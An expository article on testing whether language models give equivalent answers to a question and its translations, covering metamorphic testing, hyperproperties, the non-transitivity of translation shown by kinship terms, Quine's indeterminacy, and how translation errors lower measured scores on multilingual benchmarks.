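# Cross-lingual answer consistency in language models, with translation as the test of sameness

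## The requirement that translated questions get the same answer

Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a language model gives equivalent answers to a question and its translations, whether or not the answers are correct. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues; chat systems such as ChatGPT run on one. In *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) tested several models of the time on facts and found low average agreement between languages. In the one model family they tested at several sizes, larger models were barely more consistent. The same trained model usually serves every language, so it might be expected to use the same facts and the same rules about what to refuse in each. Later work has studied chat models and requests that a model ought to refuse.

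In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, in twelve languages, who invented the radio and who deserved credit for twenty other disputed inventions and discoveries. On the radio, the models named the Russian Alexander Popov in 85 per cent of answers to Russian prompts and in about half of answers to prompts in other languages. They named the Italian Guglielmo Marconi in nearly every answer, whatever the language. Credit for the radio is disputed, so neither kind of answer is plainly wrong, but a Russian and a Portuguese reader who ask the same question in their own languages will often get different accounts.

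One harmful request asks how to avoid detection when downloading pirated software. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) includes a good refusal of this request, with reasons and legal alternatives. The report describes a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes gave two models the same prompts in ten languages. For some other prompts, annotators working in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili saw the models open with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions anyway. If a model refused the piracy request in English but answered it in Malay with a warning and partial instructions, a Malay speaker would get help that an English speaker was refused for the same request.

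Differences of this kind tend to grow where training text is scarce. Researchers call a language high-resource if it has plenty of text and annotated data for training, as English does, and low-resource if it has little. The scale is gradual and does not follow the number of speakers. Cantonese has over 85 million native speakers, yet the Canadian contributors to the joint exercise knew of only one openly downloadable model documented as supporting it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) divides languages into three tiers. Averaged over model families, the models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9 per cent in the middle tier and 43.9 per cent in low-resource languages.

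### The requirement in symbols

The expectation that both examples disappoint fits in one line:

$$\text{for all questions } q \text{ and } q':\quad T(q,q') \;\Rightarrow\; E\big(f(q),\,f(q')\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, treated as a function that takes a question and returns an answer. $T(q,q')$ holds when $q'$ is a translation of $q$, and the two questions are then called a translation pair. $E$ is answer equivalence, the rule for when two answers in different languages count as the same. Harmful requests count as questions, and refusals count as answers.

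"Germany" and "Alemania" name the same country but are spelled differently, so $E$ cannot in general require identical spelling. Some experiments are designed so that comparing spelling is enough. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) translates factual claims into several languages but keeps the answer words TRUE and FALSE in English, so two answers agree exactly when the words match. For refusals, a coarse $E$ may be enough, with two answers equivalent if both refuse or both comply.

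Ideally $E$ is an equivalence relation, which means that it is reflexive (every answer is equivalent to itself), symmetric (if $a$ is equivalent to $b$, then $b$ is equivalent to $a$) and transitive (if $a$ is equivalent to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, then $a$ is equivalent to $c$). Such a relation sorts things into classes that don't overlap, as "born in the same year" sorts people. "Lives within a mile of" doesn't sort people this way, because a chain of near neighbours can stretch across a country. It is harder to say whether $T$ is also an equivalence relation.

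The arrow in the formula runs one way, so translated questions must get the same answer, but questions that are not translations of each other may get the same answer too. A model that replied to every question in every language with the same apology would fully satisfy the requirement. Consistency is therefore desirable alongside other qualities, and a high consistency score alone does not show that a model is good.

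### Testing without an answer key

Software testers call any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct an oracle. The oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or when using one is impractical. This problem is acute for language models. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that many language model tasks allow several acceptable outputs, and that hand-labelled answers cannot cover the range of things people ask.

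Metamorphic testing is a way around this. The tester takes an input, changes it in a way that should have a known effect on the output, runs the program on both versions and compares the results. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general form as $\mathcal{R}_i \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o$, meaning that if relation $\mathcal{R}_i$ holds between the inputs, relation $\mathcal{R}_o$ should hold between the outputs. The cross-lingual requirement is the special case in which $T$ is the input relation and $E$ is the output relation.

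A small example in one language shows how the method catches an error. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026), in *LLMORPH*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a sentence stating that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque. They asked which geological features glaciers form, and told the model to write "unknown" if the sentence did not settle it. The model wrote "unknown". They then added some stray spaces to the input and asked again, and this time the model wrote "cirque". Extra spaces cannot change what the sentence settles, so at least one of the two answers was wrong, and the program that compared them could register a fault with no stored answer to consult. (The right answer was "unknown": the sentence names the place where a glacier forms, and leaves open what a glacier goes on to form.)

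The same reasoning applies to translation under two assumptions. The translation must leave the set of correct answers unchanged, and the question must have only one correct answer. If both hold, two answers that are not equivalent show that the model has erred at least once, though not in which language. The radio example breaks the second assumption because its question has several right answers, so differing answers to it don't show an error.

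Agreement is much less informative than disagreement. In their 2025 study, Cho and colleagues ran some 560,000 metamorphic tests on inputs for which they had the correct answers. In about 53 per cent of cases the model passed the test and its original answer was right; in about 27 per cent it passed although its original answer was wrong. So about a third of the passes hid an error, because a model that gets a question wrong often gets the altered question wrong in the same way. The models (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2) are old, and the exact share would surely differ today, but the method still cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently. One alteration was to translate the text into another language and back again. The model's answers to the original and the returned wording failed to match in 16 per cent of roughly 23,000 such tests. Since the model never had to answer in the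 second language, this figure is only indirect evidence about cross-lingual consistency.

### Why it takes two runs

No single run can prove that a model violates the cross-lingual requirement. Many other requirements on a program apply to each run separately. For example, a program violates "never reveal a password" if it prints a password in a single run. But suppose a model answers the question $q$ with the text $a$. However strange $a$ is, a perfectly consistent model could have produced the same run, because a model that answers $a$ to every question is consistent.

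Two runs can show that a model violates the requirement, if it answers $q$ with $a$ and a translation $q'$ with $a'$, and the two answers are not equivalent. A deterministic model, which always returns the same output for the same input, would repeat both answers, so further testing would not change the result.

Computer scientists use the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement that concerns a program's runs taken together. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) defines it as "a property of properties" and credits Clarkson and Schneider with recognising the role of hyperproperties in security. A property is a set of permitted runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so it can rule out combinations of runs that are each harmless alone. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah, 2019) defines a hyperproperty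 as $k$-safety if every system that violates it has a set of at most $k$ finite pieces of behaviour that no continuation or additional runs could make acceptable. The cross-lingual requirement is $k$-safety with $k = 2$. "Safety" here means that finite evidence can establish a violation, and has nothing to do with harmful requests.

Their standard example of a 2-safety property is noninterference, a rule against leaking secrets. If two runs receive the same low-security inputs, they must produce the same low-security outputs; a difference would mean that secret information had leaked. Replacing "the same inputs" with $T$ and "the same outputs" with $E$ gives the cross-lingual requirement. The language of the question corresponds to the secret, since it should not affect the content of the answer.

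Each piece of evidence is a pair of answers, one to a question and one to its translation. A single mismatched pair can show that a model fails the requirement, but showing that it meets the requirement would take testing every translation pair.

### Models that sample their answers

Most chat models are not deterministic. They compute a probability for each possible next word and draw one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they draw unlikely words. Zheng and colleagues note that outputs can vary even when the system always takes the most likely word, because of details of software and hardware.

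When answers are sampled, two differing answers are weak evidence that language affects what the model says. A model might credit Popov with probability 0.6 and Marconi with probability 0.4 in both Russian and English. A Russian answer and an English answer, drawn independently, would then disagree with probability $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$, and two Russian answers would disagree just as often. Cho and colleagues measured the effect of chance on their English tests by repeating every failed test nine more times. Only 28 per cent failed all ten times, and 38 per cent failed in half of the runs or fewer. The safety institutes' joint exercise used a single run per language, after some checks that repeated runs agreed, and its contributors list the use of a single run among its limitations.

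What one can require of such a model is that its whole distribution of answers stay nearly the same from one language to the other. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, define this by a round trip. Start from a question $q$ in the first language, translate it, let the model answer in the second language, and translate the answer back. Repeated many times, this gives a distribution $R(\cdot \mid q)$ over answers in the first language, which one can compare with the distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid q)$ that the model produces when it answers $q$ directly:

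$$D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid q)\;\|\;R^{\alpha}(\cdot \mid q)\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

$D$ is a divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions that is zero when they are identical, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap allowed. The same requirement applies to questions that start in the second language. In this version the translator supplies both relations, $T$ for the outward translation and $E$ for the return, so a poor translator can make a consistent model look inconsistent.

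Three random steps in a row blur the result, so Liu and colleagues raise the round-trip distribution to a positive power $\alpha$ and rescale it. They count the model as consistent if any such power closes the gap. A power preserves the order of the answers and changes only how strongly the top answer leads the rest. With two possible answers, a suitable power turns a split of 60 to 40 into one of 90 to 10. A model that gives an answer nine times in ten in English and six times in ten in Korean can therefore pass with $\varepsilon = 0$, though users in the two languages would have rather different experiences.

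Comparing raw frequencies does detect such a difference. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, asked for each fact ten times at each of two temperatures, converted the answers into English and measured the distance between the frequencies in each pair of languages. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a distribution, and no finite number can show with certainty whether two distributions match, so consistency in sampling models has to be judged statistically and can't be refuted by just two runs.

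### Consistency, accuracy and the language of the reply

Consistency is easy to confuse with accuracy because a model that was always right on questions with one answer would also be consistent on them. But a model can also be consistent and wrong. The table shows the four cases for a question with one correct answer, using invented replies about the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

| Case | Reply in English | Reply in Spanish | Consistent? | Does comparing the replies reveal an error? |
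|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Canberra | Canberra | Yes | There is none |
| One right | Canberra | Sídney | No | Yes |
| Both wrong, alike | Sydney | Sídney | Yes | No |
| Both wrong, differently | Sydney | Melbourne | No | Yes |

Researchers' measures differ on the third case. Qi and colleagues count it as consistent. In their tests, BLOOM-3b, a multilingual model, completed one factual prompt correctly in English, Spanish and Vietnamese, and another with the same wrong answer in all three. They take both results as signs that the three languages share knowledge within the model. *Fair Fact-Checking* uses a narrower measure, the share of claims judged correctly in English that the model also judges correctly in the other language. This excludes claims that the model gets wrong in English, so the figure mixes consistency with accuracy and makes English the standard. The fourth case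 cannot occur there either, because two wrong replies must match when the only answers are TRUE and FALSE.

Accuracy scores for separate languages give only limited information about consistency. If a model scores 80 per cent in one language and 60 in another on the same questions, at least 20 questions in every hundred must fall under "one right". Similarly, provided that every language received the same prompts, the fall in refusals from 87.9 to 43.9 per cent means that, for an average pairing of a high-resource with a low-resource language, the model refused at least 44 prompts in a hundred in the first language but not in the second. Equal scores do not guarantee consistency, since a model that scores 70 per cent in both languages may be right in both on anywhere from 40 to 70 questions in a hundred. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) finds that models still answer the same trivia questions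 unequally well in six languages, so their answers must be somewhat inconsistent, and probably more so than the differences in score alone would imply.

Researchers can also measure consistency on questions that have no correct answer. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) had models take positions on political votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 per cent of the votes, and a model from the French company Mistral did so on 50.0 per cent.

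A model can also reply in the wrong language. Asked in Spanish for the country whose capital is Berlin, it may write "Germany", which is correct and means the same as its answer to the English question. *PolyFact* (2026) reports correct answers given in English to questions in other Latin-script languages. A scoring program that looks only for "Alemania" would record such a reply as an error, and then as an inconsistency. How often models reply in the wrong language depends on the model and the task. In the study of disputed inventions, the models replied in the language of the question 99.2 per cent of the time without being told to, while annotators in the joint exercise found mixed-language replies in every language except English and French. Replying in the user's language is a reasonable but separate requirement, and $E$ should compare answers by meaning.

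A verdict of inconsistency is therefore reliable only if $T$ and $E are right. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 reported violations by hand and judged 62 per cent of them to be real faults of the model. The most common cause of false alarms was an error in $T$, where the altered input had changed too much or too little. Others came from errors in $E$, where the comparison program failed to match two answers that agreed. Those tests were almost entirely in English. Testing across languages requires deciding when one question translates another ($T$) and when two answers are the same ($E$).

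## Whether translation is an equivalence relation

Ordinary translation ($T$) is not an equivalence relation. If it were, testing would be much simpler. Each question would share a single class with all its translations. If answer equivalence ($E$) were also an equivalence relation, a tester working in twelve languages could compare English with each of the other eleven and infer the rest, instead of making all 66 pairwise comparisons.

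### Reflexivity and symmetry

Reflexivity requires counting "Who was her uncle?" as a translation of itself, which does no harm, although nobody would normally call it one. The cross-lingual requirement then also requires a model to answer the same question in the same way twice, which a model that samples its answers may fail to do. Repeating a sentence doesn't always repeat the question, though. The correct answer to "What time is it?" changes every minute, and the answer to "Who was her uncle?" depends on who "her" refers to. So $T$ has to relate sentences together with the circumstances in which someone asks them, including the place, which people often leave unstated.

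Some definitions of translation guarantee symmetry. In *Symmetry*, Van Noord (1994) calls two sentences possible translations of each other if they have the same "syntactic meaning", a relation that holds in both directions. Defining translation as the best match doesn't guarantee symmetry, because the best English word for the Chinese *jiùjiu*, a mother's brother, is nearly always "uncle", but the best Chinese word for "uncle" depends on which uncle is meant.

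Des Tombe (1992) concludes in *Is Translation Symmetric?* that perfect translation is symmetric but imperfect translation is not, because translators tend to weaken the claims in a text. A translator can comfortably replace "my elder brother" with "my brother", because dropping the detail leaves a true statement true. The translator should hesitate to do the reverse, because it adds a detail that the author never gave.

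In December 2021, Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues asked Google Translate to translate "My brother is three years younger than me" into five languages (*Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons*, 2022). Only the Russian translation was right. Hungarian, Japanese, Korean and Mongolian have separate everyday words for elder and younger brothers, and in all four the system chose a word for an elder brother, which made the sentence mean "My elder brother is three years younger than me." The Korean word also implied that the speaker was male. Current systems may well do better on this sentence, but they still have to choose a word. If a system translates "Is my brother older than me?" into Japanese using the word for an elder brother, the question already contains its answer.

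Grammar can force such choices too. The linguist Roman Jakobson observed in 1959 that languages differ mainly in what their speakers must express, since speakers of any language can add the rest if they want to. His example was "I hired a worker". A Russian translator has to pick a noun that shows the worker's sex and a verb form that shows whether the hiring was completed. But Russian has no articles, so the translation need not show whether it was "a worker" or "the worker". Someone who translates the Russian back into English has to guess the article and may leave out the worker's sex.

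### The "uncle" argument

The question "Who was her uncle?" shows that ordinary translation is not transitive. Chinese has no everyday word as general as "uncle". A translator may write *Tā jiùjiu shì shéi?* ("Who was her mother's brother?") or *Tā shūshu shì shéi?* ("Who was her father's younger brother?"). There are other words for a father's elder brother and for the husbands of aunts. Either translation is acceptable if the text doesn't specify which uncle is meant, and either can be translated back into English as "Who was her uncle?" But the two Chinese questions are not translations of each other.

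The table gives the correct answers for two invented women. The first had two uncles, her mother's brother Wei and her father's younger brother Jun. The second had only one uncle, her mother's brother Wei.

| Question | Correct answers for the first woman | Correct answer for the second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Who was her uncle? | Wei, Jun | Wei |
| Who was her *jiùjiu*? | Wei | Wei |
| Who was her *shūshu*? | Jun | She had none |

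Suppose that a model meets the cross-lingual requirement in full. For either woman, the following argument shows that it must make a mistake.

1. The model gives equivalent answers to the two questions in every translation pair.
2. Answer equivalence is symmetric and transitive.
3. The English question forms a translation pair with the *jiùjiu* question, and another with the *shūshu* question.
4. So the model gives equivalent answers to the two Chinese questions.
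5. No answer is correct for both Chinese questions.
6. So the model answers at least one of them wrongly.

By the same argument, a model that knew the whole family and answered every question correctly would violate the requirement. That is a serious defect in a standard meant to detect faults. Using only questions with a single correct answer in English doesn't fix it, because the second woman had exactly one uncle and the argument also applies to her.

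The argument relies on the transitivity of $E$ and does not assume that translation is transitive. Because $E$ is transitive, the requirement extends along any chain of translations, so two questions connected by a chain must get the same answer even if they are not translations of each other.

Such cases are unusually common among kinship terms, but they occur elsewhere too. Khishigsuren and colleagues note that Korean has one word for cooked rice and another for uncooked, but none for rice in general. "How many calories are there in 100 grams of rice?" therefore has two natural Korean translations, and the correct figure for uncooked rice is well over twice the figure for cooked. Languages also divide up the meanings of verbs differently. *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection* describes an old commercial system that had 13 Chinese verbs to choose from when translating English "break". Given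 157 English sentences containing "break", it used the same Chinese verb 107 times, as a kind of default, and translated "break" correctly in only 30 sentences.

Grammar alone can produce the same pattern. The Turkish question *Annesi kimdi?* means "Who was his mother?" or "Who was her mother?", because the possessive ending covers both. If the conversation has mentioned a man and a woman, the two English questions have different answers, though both are acceptable translations of the Turkish.

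### Three ways out

One remedy is to forbid lossy translations, those that add or drop information that could affect the answer. "Uncle" would then have to become a Chinese phrase meaning "mother's brother, father's brother or aunt's husband", because Chinese has no short, fixed expression for the concept. Linguists call this a lexical gap. Khishigsuren and colleagues compiled 37,370 gaps for 198 kinship concepts across 699 languages. In 50 English sentences they put together to test the translation of kinship terms, they counted 19 gaps for Hungarian and 6 for Russian, with the other three languages in between. A strict rule would put a clumsy phrase in many of these places, and a model may respond differently to a phrase that nobody would type.

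Translators often prefer a broader word to a clumsy phrase. Khishigsuren and colleagues recommend this when no exact equivalent exists, for instance using the Hungarian *testvér* ("sibling") for "brother", because they consider losing a little information better than adding false information. *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (2023) likewise warns that a narrower word may introduce a meaning that the author did not intend. This is good advice for statements, since a broader word can make a statement weaker without making it false. In a question, however, a broader word can allow new answers. A sister is a correct answer to "Who was her sibling?" but not to "Who was her brother?"

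Another remedy is to add context. "Who was her uncle, her mother's brother?" leaves the Chinese translator only *jiùjiu*. This works well for a fixed pair of languages, but with more languages, the writer of the question has to foresee every distinction that any of them requires. "Her father's brother" would be specific enough for many, but Northern Sami, like Chinese, has one word for a father's elder brother and another for a younger one. Each language added to a test may therefore require more context in questions that had seemed specific enough. The added context also makes the questions more precise than the ones people ask, so a model could be consistent on all of them and still give an English and a Chinese user different answers about an uncle.

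The remaining option is to accept a relation that is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, like "lives within a mile of". Accepting this for translation alone doesn't help, because the argument relied on the transitivity of answer equivalence, so $E$ has to become looser. A tester might count two answers as matching if they have at least one name in common. "Wei and Jun", in reply to the English question, then matches both "Wei" and "Jun", although these do not match each other, and an accurate model can pass. But a model that answers the English question with "Wei" alone, which is correct, still fails against "Jun", and a model that lists every relative it can think of gains an unfair advantage. The tester also has to go back to making all 66 comparisons, because the Chinese and Korean answers can each match the English one without matching each other.

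Of these remedies, forbidding lossy translations addresses the problem most directly, because the argument fails if the *jiùjiu* and *shūshu* questions don't count as translations of the English one. But it is hard to say which losses matter.

### Longer chains

Small losses can add up even where no single word is to blame. Suppose that a question passes through five translations in a row, and that each step preserves it with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that all five preserve it is

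$$0.98^5 \approx 0.90$$

A chain of two steps, with English in the middle, gives 0.96. The 0.98 per step is only an illustration, as real error rates vary a good deal between languages. The errors are also probably not independent, because a word that is hard to translate once is likely to be hard the next time. However the errors are related, the chance of at least one in five steps is at most five times 0.02, or 0.10, so the probability that all five steps succeed lies between 0.90 and 0.98, with the independent case near the bottom of that range.

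A later step can also undo an earlier mistake. "Uncle" may wrongly become *shūshu* and then "uncle" again. A person who sees only the first and last questions in the chain would not notice the mistake.

Researchers face the same problem when they automatically build, say, an Indonesian–Hungarian dictionary from an Indonesian–English one and an English–Hungarian one. *A Generalized Constraint Approach to Bilingual Dictionary Induction for Low-Resource Language Families* (2020) finds that words with several meanings cause problems only when they belong to the middle language. The problems are smallest among closely related languages, if the middle word has no meanings that the outer words lack.

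*From Pivots to Graphs* (2021) describes two ways of filtering out the bad links. One accepts a link between two words if they share at least two translations in the middle language, or if following the dictionaries from the first word leads to only one possible result. The other uses many languages at once and looks for loops of translations that pass through both words and return to the start. Confidence in the link is higher when the words in the loop are more densely connected. Both methods check for evidence that translation is transitive in each case instead of assuming it. Testers of language models who rely on English as a middle language would benefit from a similar check.

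### Theories of sameness of meaning

We could decide which losses matter in a principled way by defining when two sentences mean the same. One long-standing definition uses truth conditions, the circumstances in which a sentence is true. "Snow is white" and *Der Schnee ist weiss* have the same meaning, on this view, because any circumstance that makes one true makes the other true. Similarly, two questions are the same if they have the same true answers in every possible circumstance. This is an equivalence relation by construction, and it separates the three questions about uncles, because their answers differ in some possible families. But it is too coarse for other questions. "Is 7 a prime number?" and "Is 11 a prime number?" have the same answer in every possible circumstance, yet no translator would translate one as the other.

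Translation scholars use the word "equivalence" more loosely than mathematicians do. Rabadán Álvarez (2022), in *Equivalence*, traces the debate back to Jakobson and describes how little agreement there has been since. The best-known distinction is Eugene Nida's (1964), between formal and dynamic equivalence. Formal equivalence matches the linguistic units of the original as accurately as possible. Dynamic equivalence aims to give new readers the same understanding the first readers had, by finding "the closest natural equivalent" to the message. Nida worked on the Bible, and his approach allows a translator to replace something new readers would not recognise with something they would.

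Either kind of translation can change the answer to a question. The Spanish *estar como una rosa*, literally "to be like a rose", means to be in good health. If a question using this idiom is translated into English word for word, it becomes a question about whether someone is like a rose, and the answer might be no even for a person in excellent health. Dynamic equivalence handles the idiom well but can change other answers. A translator might reasonably replace baseball with football to help European readers follow a story, but the number of players a team fields would then change from nine to eleven. Dynamic equivalence is also not an equivalence relation. "Uncle" is the closest natural English for several Chinese words, but those words can't all be the closest natural Chinese for "uncle".

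According to the translation theorist Anthony Pym, the German scholar Werner Koller recognised that merely requiring a translation to be equivalent to its original posits "a relation devoid of content". The requirement must specify how the two are equivalent, and Koller listed five respects, including the things the text refers to, its associations and its effect on the reader. Skopos theory, which judges a translation by its purpose for the new readers, treats equivalence as an exceptional case. For a factual question, the two versions must be equivalent in whatever settles the answer. For a request that a model may refuse, tone and associations can matter as well.

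### Quine's indeterminacy

W. V. O. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that there is no fact about which translation is correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the thought experiment behind this claim, in which a translator meets a speaker of an entirely unknown language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". She tests her guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting when the speaker agrees. But a second translator could render the word as "undetached rabbit-part" and fit the same observations, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one.

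A natural objection is that the translator could point at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would seem to rule out "rabbit part" as a translation. Quine answered that the test assumes a translation of "is the same as". If the speaker's phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", a yes also fits "rabbit part". Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed stronger versions of the objection. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard defended Quine, arguing that a translator can always adjust the rival translation to fit, however odd it becomes.

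Quine's second argument was about whole theories. Different scientific theories can fit all possible observations equally well. Suppose the translator holds theory A, and theory B is such a rival. She can translate all the speaker's sentences about what is immediately observable and still be free to attribute either A or B to him. Quine was a physicalist, who held that the physical facts settle every fact. Since they do not settle whether the speaker holds A or B, Quine concluded that there is no fact about which one he holds.

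Noam Chomsky objected that all science goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that choosing a theory of nature settles the facts about tables and trees but still leaves translation open. Robert Kirk argued that Quine's second argument either assumes the conclusion of the first or fails to prove its own. John Searle, Simon Blackburn and Hans-Johann Glock raised probably the most damaging objection, which is that if Quine were right, what speakers mean would be indeterminate even to them, and it is very hard to believe that people don't know whether they mean rabbits or parts of rabbits. The dispute continues in George's *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014), which argues that the doctrine escapes the charge of paradox but leaves Quine with a different problem that he cannot solve.

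The argument about rabbits poses little threat to the cross-lingual requirement. Both translations make the same whole sentences true, so a yes-or-no question about the rabbit has the same answer under either. The argument about theories is more troubling, because it allows a sentence to be true on one translation and false on another. If it succeeds, two questions are a translation pair only relative to a chosen scheme of translation. Testers could accept this, provided they use one scheme throughout and say which. Quine himself accepted that translation works in practice, and that translators have good practical reasons to prefer "rabbit".

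With "uncle", transitivity fails even though the facts about meaning are clear. No observation of the speaker can distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit-parts, but *jiùjiu* and *shūshu* are easy to tell apart. A Chinese speaker who knows the family will agree that Wei is her *jiùjiu* and deny that he is her *shūshu*, so the two words are not translations of each other, although both translate as "uncle".

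### How survey researchers check translations

People who run international surveys and school tests have had to settle these matters in practice. A survey on trust has no answer key, and its results can't be compared across countries if the Polish and Portuguese questions differ in meaning.

The best-known check is back-translation, which the psychologist Richard Brislin described in 1970. One bilingual person translates the questions, and a second translates them back without having seen the original. The researchers then compare the two versions in the original language, revise wherever they differ, and repeat the process if necessary. They can do this without knowing the other language, but they may miss changes in meaning. For example, "uncle" can become *shūshu* (a father's younger brother) and return as "uncle", so the two versions match. Brislin warned that translators may share conventions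 for words that have no real equivalent, and that a skilled back-translator can make sense of a poor translation.

cApStAn, a firm that checks translated tests, says that back-translation helps to detect mistranslations but does not always reveal flaws in equivalence. It prefers notes on each question that tell translators what to watch for, combined with a reviewer who can be relied on to report problems. Coulthard (2013), in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, goes further and argues that expert translators make the backward step unnecessary. cApStAn sells translation checking, so its preference is not disinterested, but the "uncle" case supports it: a note saying "either parent's brother" would help where back-translation might not.

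Many large surveys now use team translation instead. Two translators work separately, then discuss their differences with a reviewer and someone who knows the survey's subject. An adjudicator makes the final choice, and the team tests the questions on a small group of respondents before the main survey. The team compares the translation directly with the original, so it can notice that *shūshu* is narrower than "uncle" even if back-translation would have returned "uncle".

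Statisticians can also look for trouble in the responses. A question has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying ability or attitude are equally likely to give each response, whichever language they answer in:

$$P(X = x \mid \theta,\, g) = P(X = x \mid \theta)$$

Here $X$ is the response, $\theta$ is the ability or attitude and $g$ is the language group. If French and German pupils who do equally well on the rest of a mathematics test get very different results on one question, it is reasonable to suspect the translation. The method cannot detect a translation that makes every question harder by a similar amount, because the pupils then look less able. This limits its use on a language model, because the tester wants to find out whether the model is equally able in both languages and so cannot assume it when checking the questions. The tester can avoid this problem by trying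 both versions on people, if enough are available.

### Answer-preserving translation

Survey researchers need more than a tester of factual answers does, since a slight change of tone can shift how people report their attitudes. The cross-lingual requirement can make do with less. Call a translation answer-preserving if it leaves the set of correct answers to the question unchanged. Writing $A(q)$ for that set, and counting answers as one if $E$ counts them as the same, the requirement becomes

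$$T(q,q') \text{ and } A(q) = A(q') \;\Rightarrow\; E\big(f(q),\,f(q')\big)$$

$T$ must stay in the formula because unrelated questions can share an answer. "What is the capital of France?" and "Where is the Louvre?" can both be answered "Paris", but neither is a translation of the other.

The "uncle" argument now fails at its third step. For the woman with two uncles, Wei and Jun are both correct answers to the English question, but only one of them is correct for each Chinese question, so neither Chinese version is answer-preserving. For the woman whose only uncle was Wei, only the *jiùjiu* version is answer-preserving. If every step in a chain leaves the set of correct answers unchanged, the last question has the same correct answers as the first, even if its wording has changed too much for anyone to call it a translation. A model can therefore answer every question correctly and still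 meet the requirement, by choosing one correct answer for each chain of questions and keeping to it.

Preserving the answer is a weaker condition than sameness of meaning. "Uncle" and *jiùjiu* differ in meaning for both women, but for the second woman the difference doesn't affect the answer. Only someone who knows her family can tell this, so the definition may seem circular. Checking whether a translation is answer-preserving seems to require the correct answers to both questions. Anyone who had those could mark the model's answers directly, and the point of comparing translations was to find errors without an answer key.

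A bilingual judge can often compare two questions without knowing the answer to either, because the judge only has to know what would settle each question. Few people know the nine-hundredth decimal digit of pi, but anyone who reads English and Spanish can see whether two questions both ask for it. Judges can find mistranslations in the same way. If someone translates "Which countries have more than a billion inhabitants?" into Spanish with *un billón*, which means a million million, a competent judge will see that the number has changed without needing to know that India and China qualify for the English question and no country qualifies for the Spanish one.

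In effect, the judge applies the stricter test of truth conditions, checking whether the two questions could have different answers under any circumstances. If they could not, the translation is answer-preserving whatever the facts are. The judge will reject some translations that happen to be harmless, such as *jiùjiu* for the woman with one uncle. This wastes a few questions but does not cause a model to be wrongly judged inconsistent.

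The reply works for many questions, but not for those where the judge must know the subject as well as the languages. "How do I kill a child process?" is a routine question about stopping a program that another program has started. A translator who doesn't recognise the term may produce a question about killing a child, which a model should refuse to answer, and a judge who doesn't know the term either may accept the translation. Questions in medicine or law contain many such terms, and in a low-resource language it may be hard to find a judge who knows both the language and the field.

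## How translation errors distort the results

For a tester, a translation is wrong if it doesn't preserve the answer. In the French version of one multiple-choice question, for example, the option "Wrong" became *Faux*, which usually means "false". The English question called for a moral judgement, but the French one seemed to be about whether something was true. A model that had solved the English question failed the French one, and anyone who looked only at the scores would have attributed the failure to the model's French.

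The example comes from *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how far such errors lower language models' scores. The study measures accuracy, but a question that a model gets right only in English also lowers its measured consistency.

### Marking the errors

Thellmann and colleagues used five English benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that the commercial service DeepL had translated into 20 official languages of the European Union. The benchmarks cover academic and professional subjects (MMLU), school science (ARC), arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), likely continuations of a text (HellaSwag) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

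They recorded errors using a reduced form of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for judging translations. The annotator marks the exact stretch of incorrect text, called a span, and gives it a type and a severity. Some types concern accuracy, such as omissions, additions and mistranslations, and others concern grammar and style. A major error changes the meaning or could mislead a reader, while a minor one leaves the meaning largely intact. Translating "uncle" as *jiùjiu* (a mother's brother) would be an over-translation, because it adds detail that the English lacks.

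MQM counts more things as errors than the cross-lingual requirement does. A spelling mistake or an awkward phrase is an error under MQM but usually doesn't change the correct answer, whereas a changed unit often does. In one Danish arithmetic problem, Tim lives 3 km from his school instead of 2 miles, which changes the calculation. In a Slovene problem, feet became metres. In another Slovene item, the options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" both became *Ni napačno, ni napačno*, so two of the answers were identical.

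Professional translators and linguists marked errors in 225 translated items, 25 in each of nine languages. Each language had only one annotator, so the level of agreement between professionals is unknown. Thellmann and colleagues compared the professionals' annotations with those of four language models and xCOMET-XXL, a program built to find translation errors. They scored each system by F1, which combines precision (the share of the system's marked spans that the professional also marked) and recall (the share of the professional's spans that the system found). Two spans counted as the same if they overlapped by at least 80 per cent of the shorter one.

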